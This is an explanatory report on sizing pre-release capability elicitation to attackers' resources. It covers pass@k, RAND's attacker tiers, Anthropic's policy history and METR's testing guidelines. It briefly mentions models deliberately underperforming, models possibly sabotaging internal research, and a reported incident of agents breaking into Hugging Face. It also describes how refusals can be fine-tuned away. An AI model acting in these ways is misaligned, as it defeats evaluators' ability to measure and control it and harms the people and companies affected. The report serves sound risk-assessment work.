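# Sizing AI capability elicitation to the resources of plausible attackers

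## Elicitation budgets and the attackers used to set them

Companies that build advanced AI models, and some government institutes, test new models before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a power company's network or grow a dangerous virus. These tests measure what the testers managed to get out of the model, which may be less than it can do. Capability elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's best performance on a task, and the elicitation budget is all the resources the testers use for that work. One way to set the budget is to estimate the resources a plausible attacker could use on the same model, and then use at least as much.

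Elicitation starts once a model has finished its training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists the usual techniques. Testers write prompts that push the model to plan or to break a task into steps. They give it a command line or internet access, generate many answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise each other. They also build scaffolding, software around the model that lets it work in steps with tools and memory. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on chosen examples. UK AISI cites research that found improvements from such techniques comparable to using five to twenty times as much computing in training.

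### Why a score needs a stated budget

Suppose a model solves a hacking challenge in two attempts out of every hundred, and each attempt costs $2 in computing. A tester who runs the challenge once will almost certainly see a failure and may well report that the model cannot do it. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which evaluators write as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 2%, five attempts cost $10 and have about a 10% chance of producing at least one success, while a hundred attempts cost $200 and have about an 87% chance. The model is the same in all three tests, so the tester's report applies only to a $2 budget.

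Choosing k therefore means making an assumption about the attacker. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, asks whether pass@5 or pass@100 better reflects the time and money an actor can sustain, and finds that company safety policies mostly leave such questions open. Pass@k also assumes that the attacker can recognize a successful attempt, so it overstates the ability of attackers who can't. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the standard format for hacking tests, success yields a hidden string of text, so anyone can tell which attempt worked. But someone with a hundred candidate laboratory protocols, two of them sound, must pay for each laboratory trial to find out which ones work.

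Real comparisons are messier than the arithmetic. In a study commissioned by UK AISI and published as *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), the American research organisation RAND gave people AI assistance on hacking challenges. The benefit from AI was not statistically significant, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that the researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. It solved each one in under an hour with little guidance, for less than $20 in total. The agent ran on newer models, so extra elicitation explains only part of the change. Still, anyone relying on the first result alone would have badly underestimated what a novice with $20 would soon be able to do.

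### What an elicitation budget consists of

An elicitation budget consists of compute, skilled labour, data, time and access to the model. Some of these are much easier to buy than others.

Computing is the easy resource to budget. It includes training compute, used for fine-tuning, and inference compute, used while the model works on a task. Evaluators often count inference compute in tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how to protect a model's parameters from theft, put the cost of running a frontier model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, $1,000 buys at least 200 million tokens, so even a poor attacker can afford many attempts.

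Attackers can also hire skilled labour, but some can do so more easily than others. A company can advertise for machine learning engineers, while a terrorist cell has to find people who are both able and willing. Some expertise is also hard to pass on. Zhang draws on studies of past weapons programmes that identified tacit knowledge, which comes from hands-on experience and can't be fully written down, as a binding constraint. Anyone can assemble a fine-tuning dataset from public sources, but a state may also hold a private database of unpublished software vulnerabilities. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) points out that evaluators without such data may get less out of fine-tuning than the state would.

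More money can only partly make up for less time. A hundred attempts can run in parallel, but improving a prompt or scaffold takes repeated rounds of looking at failures, changing something and trying again. Pre-release testers usually have a deadline, while attackers start at release and can continue for as long as they like.

Money may not improve an attacker's access to a model at all. A developer's own testers can use a helpful-only model, a version that does not refuse requests, but outsiders cannot buy access to one.

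A budget stated only in dollars is therefore incomplete. Zhang describes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The money scale runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million and the time scale from under a day to over six months, and an actor can rank high on one attribute and low on another. Zhang's example is a small cell of home-grown extremists with real expertise and plenty of patience but little money and no special facilities, so ranking by money alone would place it beside a hobbyist.

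### The matching argument, step by step

Evaluators who size their budget to an attacker rely on an argument that has been set out in detail for cyberattacks by Goemans and colleagues, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and at UK AISI (then called the AI Safety Institute). Their version is a template for a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that the risk from a system is acceptable. The argument runs as follows, in the order an evaluator would use it and with their example filled in.

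1. Name the harm. Here it is the discovery and exploitation of weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply.
2. Name the threat actors who would attempt it, a threat actor being the person or group assumed to misuse the model. The example is a "technical non-expert", perhaps a data analyst or an engineer with no background in security.
3. Estimate what each actor could spend. For the non-expert this is up to $1,000 and several weeks, with commercial AI models and basic tools.
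4. Spend at least that much on eliciting the model.
5. Compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. The threshold in the example is the point at which the model would lift the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience.

The first three steps make up a threat model, which specifies who does what, with which access, to cause which harm. The last two rest on the following argument. Let S(b) be the best score anyone could get from the model with budget b. S never falls as b grows, because nobody has to use the whole budget. If the attacker can use at most b_A, the evaluators use b_E ≥ b_A, and S(b_E) is below the threshold T, then S(b_A) ≤ S(b_E) < T, so the attacker can't reach the threshold either.

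The inequality depends on two unstated conditions. First, the evaluators' team must use its budget at least as well as the attacker would, because evaluators observe only what their own team achieved and use that to stand in for S(b_E). Second, b has five components, so a surplus in one must make up for any shortfall in another. An evaluator with twice the attacker's computing but a tenth of the attacker's expertise would need some further reason to think that the extra computing makes up for the missing expertise.

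Goemans and colleagues define ordinary under-elicitation as effort that falls short of what the relevant threat actor could foreseeably manage. They treat deliberate underperformance by the model separately. Under this definition, limited effort may be enough when the threat model concerns unsophisticated people. When it concerns a state, evaluators need the best known methods of fine-tuning, tool use and scaffolding, and should refine them until further effort brings little improvement. Goemans and colleagues also suggest starting with the least demanding routes to harm, reasoning that a model that fails to enable those is unlikely to enable harder ones.

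Much depends on step three, but developers have published little detail on it. Zhang reviewed the published safety policies of twelve developers and found one that specifies a cyber attacker's education, time and budget. That policy, from the AI company Magic, describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others mention "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without elaborating. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such policies, gave one of them 75% on whether its elicitation matches the efforts of threat actors. The policy ties resources for elicitation to those of the relevant actors, but it lost marks because it does not say what those resources are. Without that detail, an evaluator could comply with almost any budget.

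Even a well-estimated budget describes one attacker at one moment. Attackers act after the test, with better tools and cheaper computing, so some developers add a safety margin to the result. There are also many attackers. In the example of the 2% challenge, an attacker who can make only five attempts succeeds about one time in ten. If fifty such attackers try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is above 99%. RAND makes the same point about its own estimates, which describe a single operation. A test that matches one amateur's budget can therefore miss much of the risk from amateurs, unless the threshold already allows for how many there are.

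The argument also applies only when there is a human attacker. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separates misuse from harm that a model causes by acting on its own. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to show that their elicitation was adequate for misuse. For autonomous harm, there is no attacker whose resources limit how much elicitation is needed, so evaluators would have to get close to the true limit of the model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to show that anyone has done so.

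### Three yardsticks and RAND's five tiers

Proposals in this field rely on three kinds of actor. The first is a criminal group with some money and skill but no state backing. The second is a state programme, which can draw on public funds, secret data and years of preparation. The third is the model's own developer, which is not an attacker in the usual sense but knows the model best, holds every version of it and can do further post-training (all training after the initial large-scale run). What the developer could achieve gives a rough ceiling on what others could achieve soon, and it is directly relevant to harms in which the model acts inside the company that built it.

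The most convenient cost figures for the criminal and the state come from *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and sorted offensive operations into five "operational capacity" tiers, OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions in full. All the figures are upper limits for a single operation.

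| Tier | People | Time | Money | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted attacks |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies; also disgruntled employees, with less money but inside access |
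| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest |

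Budgets differ by a factor of ten or a hundred from one tier to the next, so choosing the wrong tier distorts a budget far more than misjudging an actor within a tier. A crime syndicate's $1 million is a little over one per cent of the $78 million that RAND cites as the reported cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

RAND's 2024 study, however, covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and examines what it would take to stop each tier of attacker from getting them. Using its figures as elicitation budgets is an inference, and a shaky one in places. The people in its table are specialists in computer security, human intelligence and physical break-ins. RAND does not say how many of them could fine-tune a model, or how much money an operation would have left once it had the weights. The inference has some precedent,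 since Goemans and colleagues borrowed the tiers for attackers who use a model in a cyberattack, but they changed the numbers. Their non-technical novice, which they equate with OC1, has several weeks where RAND allows several days, and their security practitioner with up to ten years of experience still has only $1,000.

The money column is least reliable at the top. RAND warns that the cost of a single attack misleads when the attacker is a state, because the state has already paid for its tools and infrastructure and can reuse them. The US Department of Defense alone had at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. The same reasoning would apply to elicitation. A government that already has a computing cluster, a team and a private collection of vulnerabilities would pay very little extra to use them on a new model, which is one reason to doubt that evaluators can match a state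 at all. RAND also presents the tiers as points along a continuum and advises readers to adjust them to the threats they have in mind.

### How access changes the budget

The same $10,000 goes a very different distance depending on how the attacker reaches the model.

Most people use a model through a website or API that the developer runs. An attacker using one pays by the token and can build scaffolding, but has to spend some effort getting past refusals, and the developer can watch for misuse, tighten its filters or close the account. Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators can use fine-tuning and models that have had no safety training, while the public has only a monitored interface. This better access may let an evaluation team with modest resources match a richer attacker.

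A fine-tuning service narrows that gap. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private copy of the model on them and runs it without handing over the weights. An attacker can therefore rent a form of elicitation that would otherwise require hardware and engineers, although the provider can still inspect the uploads and withdraw the service. An evaluator who tests only the standard model leaves out a service that the developer sells.

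Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so attackers get the same access to it as evaluators. Zhang notes that users can run such a model on their own machines, switch off external filters, train away its refusals and add harmful abilities, and that the developer can neither see this nor undo it. Attackers still differ in skill. In Zhang's scale, only those at the upper levels can alter weights directly, while those lower down can at most run the model locally. But attackers have unlimited time and can use any technique invented after the release, so a budget estimated on release day will look less adequate every year. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest that a safety case for an open model may need more foresight than one for a model that its developer can take offline.

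Stolen weights give much the same freedom to far fewer people. RAND names only two other things a thief would need, which are the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND judges the architecture harder to protect than the weights and thinks a thief might infer it from them. The theft itself is the main obstacle, and it rules out most of the attackers who would gain most from a model's help. In its September 2025 safety framework, which Zhang quotes, Google DeepMind argues that the low- and medium-resourced actors whom a model would help most towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons are unlikely to pose a theft threat on the level of OC3 groups. For a closed model, evaluators should therefore set a novice's budget on the assumption of access through the public interface, and a state's on the assumption of access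 to the weights. These assumptions soon go out of date. Zhang reports an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year, so an ability worth stealing now may soon be free to download.

### The same model in different hands

With a matched budget, evaluators learn what an attacker could get out of a model, but not how much closer to the harm that brings the attacker, because attackers start from different places. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), by Carter Musheno for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes this with a metaphor of ladders and gates. The gate is the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor. The ladder is whatever the actor can use to get there: expertise, money, materials, staff, legal authority, a distribution network. Each actor already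 has part of the ladder, and a model supplies some of the missing rungs.

A single model can therefore add very different amounts of risk for a novice, a trained expert, a well-equipped organisation and a state programme. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. A model can explain uranium enrichment to an ordinary person, but without centrifuges, fissile material or a factory, that person is hardly any closer to a bomb. A state with nuclear scientists and a civilian programme already has most of what that person lacks, so help with arranging centrifuges or simulating a design could bring it significantly closer. Propaganda is similar. A model can write large amounts of text but cannot supply a trusted audience, so it is more useful to an organisation that already has one.

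In biology, how much an attacker can do with a model depends on their expertise. CSIS describes work in which researchers used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, synthesised and tested nearly 300, and recovered 16 that were viable. The work took specialists, specially fine-tuned models, DNA synthesis and long laboratory screening. A novice would have had very little use for the same models. In one study of people without expertise, those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, also without expertise, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. Models therefore made novices much more likely to write a feasible protocol but, as far as the trial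 could detect, did not bring them closer to causing harm. The trial did not test newer models, which might help more with laboratory work.

Musheno's ladder is an analogy, and its chart of rungs rests on Musheno's own analysis, but it exposes a weakness in the last step of the matching argument. A single threshold for all actors will be too strict for some and too lax for others, because the same score can mean almost nothing for a novice without a laboratory and a great deal for an institute that has one. Musheno recommends testing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each accomplish with and without the model, which would require a separate budget and threshold for each actor. The differences between actors matter least in hacking, where the whole operation happens on computers and a capable agent can do much of the work unaided. For a novice hacker, most of what remains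 may be elicitation, which cost less than $20 in RAND's retest.

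## Anthropic's rule of one per cent of training cost

Developers have published few estimates of what attackers could spend, but they know what they spent on training. Anthropic (2023) used that figure in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary commitment that ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do. The policy took effect in September 2023. Thirteen months later, Anthropic replaced the one per cent figure with a reference to "realistic attackers", and its current policy sets no elicitation budget.

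### What the 2023 policy counted as dangerous

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter security and deployment measures at each level. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model reached ASL-3 if it could substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, compared with what people can already do with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic planned to test for those signs with a set of practical computer tasks. A model also reached ASL-3 if it met either condition only after further post-training that came to "less than 1% of the total training cost".

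Anthropic used "post-training techniques" to mean the best elicitation methods it knew of at the time, including fine-tuning, scaffolding, tool use and prompt engineering. It was concerned about theft, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the dangerous knowledge, and Anthropic thought a thief could almost certainly fine-tune the refusals away for less than 1% of the training cost. Refusals were therefore largely irrelevant to whether a model belonged at ASL-3. The standard also applied at every stage of training, so a model that was dangerous before its refusal training counted even if the released version seemed harmless.

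Anthropic expected hacker groups, terrorists and industrial spies to be the first attackers to benefit. It left states, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing, to higher safety levels.

Anthropic used the percentage to define a dangerous model and set a separate limit on inference compute in its test plan. Each attempt at an autonomy task could use roughly $1,000 of compute, which Anthropic estimated was about the cost of eight hours of a human expert's work. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected that someone could easily improve on a 10% success rate. Testing one task could cost up to $10,000. Evaluators also had to raise the limit to allow for known improvements that they had not yet implemented. Anthropic based the $1,000 on the price of the labour a model might replace, so neither that figure nor the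 percentage is based on an attacker's wealth.

In the definition, "total training cost" might mean only the computing for the final training run, or it might include salaries and failed experiments. It is also unclear whether the 1% included the cost of running a scaffolded model or only the cost of fine-tuning it.

### The rule in dollars

A percentage is convenient because the developer already knows its training cost, needs no intelligence about criminals or foreign governments, and doesn't have to rewrite the rule for each larger model. It also lets evaluators change large and small models to a similar degree, whereas with a fixed sum of money they could change a large model much less than a small one. Processing a token takes about as much compute in fine-tuning as in the original training of the same model, so 1% of the training compute is enough to fine-tune on about 1% as many tokens.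 OpenAI trained GPT-3, its large model of 2020, on 300 billion tokens, so the rule would have allowed about 3 billion tokens of fine-tuning.

However, attackers have a fixed sum of money. The table compares the 1% budget for three sizes of training run with RAND's upper limits on what different groups could spend on a single operation.

| Cost of training run | 1% budget | Compared with RAND's limits |
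|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $100,000 | A tenth of the limit for crime syndicates |
| $100 million | $1 million | Equal to the limit for crime syndicates |
| $1 billion | $10 million | Equal to the limit for standard state operations; a hundredth of the limit for top-priority ones |

One per cent of GPT-4's reported training cost of $78 million is $780,000. For the leading models of 2023, the rule therefore gave a budget close to what a rich criminal group could spend, which suited Anthropic's concern about non-state attackers. But Anthropic did not derive the 1% from any attacker's means, and the match depends on training costs in that year.

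The rule matches the budget of a criminal group with $1 million only when the training run costs $100 million. For a $10 million run, evaluators would spend $100,000, which is ten times too little, and for a $1 billion run they would spend $10 million, which is ten times too much. Spending too little is the worse mistake, since evaluators may miss an ability that the group could bring out. Underspending also becomes more likely as training gets more efficient. If a developer finds a way to train an equally capable model for a tenth of the cost, the 1% budget also falls to a tenth, while the group still has $1 million. The rule would match the $1 billion budget of a top-priority state operation only if the training run cost $100 billion.

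### What post-training techniques cost in 2023

Whether 1% is enough also depends on how much that spending can improve a model. Three months after Anthropic's policy took effect, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed the main techniques for improving models in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Researchers had tested these techniques on different benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, and five extra points on one benchmark may mean much more than five on another. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same result. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with a technique, and a model without it would need training compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C.

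Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They usually searched published results for a small model that used the technique and beat a larger model that didn't. In one such study, researchers had a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 write 100 answers to each maths problem and fine-tuned a copy of it, called a verifier, to pick the best one. With the verifier, the small model outscored a 175-billion-parameter version without one. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the larger model took 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was above 26. Fine-tuning the verifier used about 0.05% of the original training compute, but each final answer then took about 200 times as much compute to produce.

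Where the published results contained no such pair, Davidson and colleagues sometimes assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. For example, a later verifier, trained on human judgements of each step in an answer, improved scores by 8 percentage points. A model with 200 times the training compute had scored 20 points higher, so the 8-point gain was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

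Some of their other estimates show how much the costs vary:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Above 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding that tests and revises several solutions | Above 10 on a programming benchmark | None | 80 times |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Above 20 for facts, maths and dates; no improvement in translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
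| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 in science and technology; above 67 in maths | 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. The fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the training compute and sometimes less than 0.01%. The paper cites an estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. A single professional hacker in RAND's scheme could afford 0.01% of that, or $5,000.

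The 1% figure therefore describes fairly well what most techniques required in 2023, but it works less well as a limit. An evaluator who stopped at 1% would have missed the fine-tuning on scientific papers, which brought one of the larger gains in maths. The small model that learned from a larger one's explanations also roughly matched ChatGPT with about a tenth of the training compute, so evaluators following the rule would have had about a tenth of the budget to test it.

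Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate. Researchers tend to report the benchmarks on which their technique does well, and the straight-line method sometimes gave implausible results, including a gain of 1,200,000 on one maths benchmark. The figure for step-by-step reasoning relied on a large, inefficiently trained comparison model, and tests on newer models gave smaller gains. Gains can also vary with model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which applies the same measure to improvements in training methods, treats the gain as a function of the compute used. Davidson and colleagues also suspect that each added technique brings a smaller gain, so evaluators cannot simply multiply the gains from several techniques.

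Their cost figures also leave out labour. The verifier that learned from human judgements used only 0.001% of the training compute, but it needed 800,000 judgements, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each. A small terrorist cell might find it much easier to buy the computing than to find the hours, so a technique whose computing costs well under 1% of the cost of training may still be out of its reach.

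### Reinforcement learning since 2024

These estimates come from a time when developers used very little compute for post-training compared with the original training run. Since late 2024 they have used far more for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever led to good answers. OpenAI used this method to build o1 and o3, "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. According to OpenAI, as reported in The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, o3's reasoning training took ten times as much compute as o1's, only four months after o1 came out.

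Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, projected the growth of reasoning training in its 2025 analysis *How far can reasoning models scale*. If reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the level of the largest total training runs perhaps within a year, by Epoch AI's estimate. Its growth would then slow to that of training compute as a whole, about fourfold a year. The timing is uncertain because the projection extrapolates from a single jump between two models, but post-training does not have to grow that far to change what 1% of training cost can buy.

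Let P be the cost of the original training run and R what the developer spends on post-training. The rule allows 0.01 × (P + R). This amount is about equal to R if R is 1% of P, about 11% of R if R is 10% of P, and 2% of R if R equals P.

In 2023, an evaluator with 1% of the training cost could afford roughly the kind of post-training that developers did themselves. Davidson and colleagues estimate, for example, that teaching GPT-3 to follow instructions took OpenAI about 0.3% of the original training compute. Once post-training costs as much as the original run, 1% pays for only a light modification. That may still be enough for someone who steals the finished model, because it already includes the developer's reinforcement learning and the thief only has to remove refusals or add tools. But an evaluator who tests a model before its reinforcement learning could not get close to the abilities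 it will have afterwards. Anthropic's 2023 policy partly addressed this problem by requiring new tests every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

An attacker's budget also matters more when post-training is expensive. If a model costs $1 billion and half of that goes on post-training, repeating the post-training would cost $500 million. A crime syndicate could not pay that, but a state or a rival developer might. METR, an evaluation group that was called ARC Evals when it advised Anthropic on the 2023 policy, has measured how much developers' post-training improves their models' capabilities.

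### The 2024 version and its realistic attackers

Anthropic dropped the percentage just as this growth began. Version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) required evaluators to show that researchers could not get sufficiently useful results on dangerous tasks "when given enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers". The evaluators had to assume that someone might steal the weights or get around the refusals, so they tested versions without safety training. They also had to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often.

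According to a footnote, Anthropic wanted to rule out dangerous abilities that a "moderately resourced group" could bring out without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. This attacker is clearly weaker than a state, which may have both. Anthropic also added headroom in case someone stole the model, or modified it through one of Anthropic's own fine-tuning products, in the months after testing.

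Anthropic explained in a changelog, reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that specific methods such as "using 1% of compute for elicitation" can go out of date as research advances, so it preferred a general requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries. At the same time, it dropped the 2023 policy's target of a sixfold safety margin between the point where a test triggered a warning and the point of real concern, measured in effective compute (a unit much like the compute-equivalent gain). Anthropic thought the science was too immature to say how large the margin should be and asked for informal forecasts instead.

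The 2024 wording fits the matching argument much better than a share of training cost does, but it has two weaknesses. It specifies no budget, team size or length of time, so an outsider cannot tell whether a given test complied. And evaluators need only enough resources to "extrapolate" to what the attacker could do, whereas in the matching argument they spend at least as much as the attacker. Extrapolating takes fewer resources and may be the only option against a rich attacker, but it works only if performance keeps improving predictably with effort.

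Anthropic had also struggled to meet its earlier standard. When it published version 2.0, it disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning or generating several answers and choosing the best. Davidson and colleagues had credited step-by-step reasoning with a gain above 9 on many benchmarks. On a test with a gain that large, leaving it out would have used up the whole sixfold margin.

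Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low. A member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team put it more precisely in a comment under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, writing that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were so far from the thresholds that even better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. That is a reasonable defence of tests on weak models, but it loses force as models approach a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that it was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that its newest model had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research.

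### What remains in the current policy

Anthropic revised the policy twice in 2025 without listing any change to the elicitation requirement. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, was a complete rewrite, and four smaller updates have followed, most recently version 3.4 on July 8. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that describes its evaluations and discusses whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, but does not say how much or tie the effort to an attacker. The policy no longer includes the requirement about realistic attackers, and the 1% rule appears only in the changelog. Anthropic says it made the change because it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

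The policy still describes attackers' resources in its capability thresholds. The threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred or so leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic's example of such a team is a programme with "millions of dollars available" and support from people with recent doctorates from top universities. The threshold for known weapons concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and Anthropic gives no sum of money. The threshold for automated research has a relative cost limit instead. One way to cross it is for models to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

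An evaluator could estimate an elicitation budget from the weapons programme's budget, but would have to make several assumptions, because the programme's millions must also pay for laboratories, materials and staff, and Anthropic does not say how much would be left for work on the model. An outside reviewer could question Anthropic about this. However, Anthropic commits to a full external review only in two cases: either a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers models that have passed the automated-research threshold, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of Anthropic's oversight bodies, requests a review.

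### Two laws that measure modifications

Lawmakers have also set thresholds for the size of a modification, but to decide who is responsible for the modified model. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Someone who fine-tuned such a model would have become responsible for the result as a new model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Below that threshold, the result would have counted as a derivative of the original model, and the original developer's duties would have extended to it.

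Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company cannot find out how much compute the original took, it uses a third of the relevant compute threshold in the Act or the guidelines.

For a model that cost $100 million to train, the threshold would be $1 million under Anthropic's old rule, $10 million under SB 1047's cost test and about $33 million under the Commission's guideline, if cost is proportional to compute. But the two legal thresholds determine who is responsible for a modified model, not how much evaluators should spend on testing the original. An evaluator who wants to know what an attacker could add cheaply should test at budgets far below both. The most compute-intensive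 technique in Davidson and colleagues' survey used about 10% of the original training compute, and SB 1047's minimum of 3 × 10^25 operations is more than the 2 × 10^25 that they cite as a common estimate for all of GPT-4's training.

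## METR and the developer's own post-training as the yardstick

Outsiders have to steal, download or rent a model before they can improve it, but the developer already has everything it needs and has commercial reasons to keep improving the model after any test. In March 2024, METR published testing guidelines that allowed for this continued improvement, along with a measurement of how much one developer's post-training had improved a model.

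### Why the developer can be the relevant actor

A model may become more dangerous after an evaluation because malicious outsiders improve it, particularly if they have stolen the weights. METR (2024) points out that the developer may also improve it before the next round of tests. An attacker with very little money then benefits from the developer's spending by waiting for the next version.

If the risk is automated AI research, the developer is also the one who will use the capability. In an example protocol for testing whether models can do harm autonomously, METR (2024) suggests that AI systems doing AI research on their own might be even more worrying than systems that acquire and pay for their own hardware. An automated researcher is worth most to a company with large computing clusters and unreleased models to work on. Such a company would elicit this capability in order to speed up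 its own work. It need not intend any harm, but harm could follow if the models sabotaged that work or if progress outpaced the company's safeguards.

The developer also uses a model before anyone else does. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during use inside the company, long before release. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development than the final version, which is what outside evaluators have usually tested.

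For such risks, the budgets of outside attackers are a poor guide. Spending $500 million on post-training, as in the example of a $1 billion model, would be fifty times RAND's limit for a standard state operation. Only attackers in RAND's top tier can spend more, and even they would lack the developer's staff and tools. The developer's budget roughly provides the limit that Barnett and Thiergart found lacking for autonomous harm, but evaluators cannot match it before each release.

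### Estimating what further work would reach

METR therefore limited its guidelines to estimating what a moderate amount of further elicitation would achieve, without doing all of it. Evaluators first fine-tune the model, at least enough that it follows instructions, uses tools and works towards a goal. They then give it the best scaffolding available, which must at least let it reason step by step, run commands and see the output, and keep track of long tasks. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, they use whichever performs best.

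They then work on a set of development tasks, reading through the failures and improving the model or scaffold, before they measure the result on separate test tasks. They treat each failure according to how easily more work would remove it:

| Kind of failure | Examples | On development tasks | On test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix, and the same fix works on almost any task | Refusing on ethical grounds; a bug that cuts off the instructions | Fix or patch every one | Fix it and rerun the task, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
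| Real: no obvious fix | Reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical concept; failing to use earlier information | Try in good faith to remove it by training or better scaffolding | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off: easy to fix on one task, but the fix may do damage on others | Checking every step so carefully that the tokens run out | Fix the most important ones, or decide to patch them | Leave what remains as a failure, or patch it if the evaluators chose to do so |

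The evaluators estimate further progress by adjusting the score for spurious failures. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 test runs and refuses to attempt another 20. A little fine-tuning could probably remove the refusals, so the evaluators may count those 20 runs as successes and report 60% without doing the fine-tuning themselves. That figure will be too high if the agent would have failed some of the 20 runs anyway. It will be too low if a new technique would improve the model's reasoning in general, because the evaluators couldn't identify that potential gain from any single failure in the transcripts.

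The method depends on sorting failures correctly. METR suggests that spurious failures caused by a model's habits should recur in the same form, and that an attentive person without special expertise should be able to spot and correct them. Evaluators can stop working on the development tasks once they have dealt with all spurious failures and every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, they need only deal with the five most important causes in addition to the spurious failures. If the agent scores much higher on the development tasks than on the test tasks, the evaluators may have tailored it to the development tasks.

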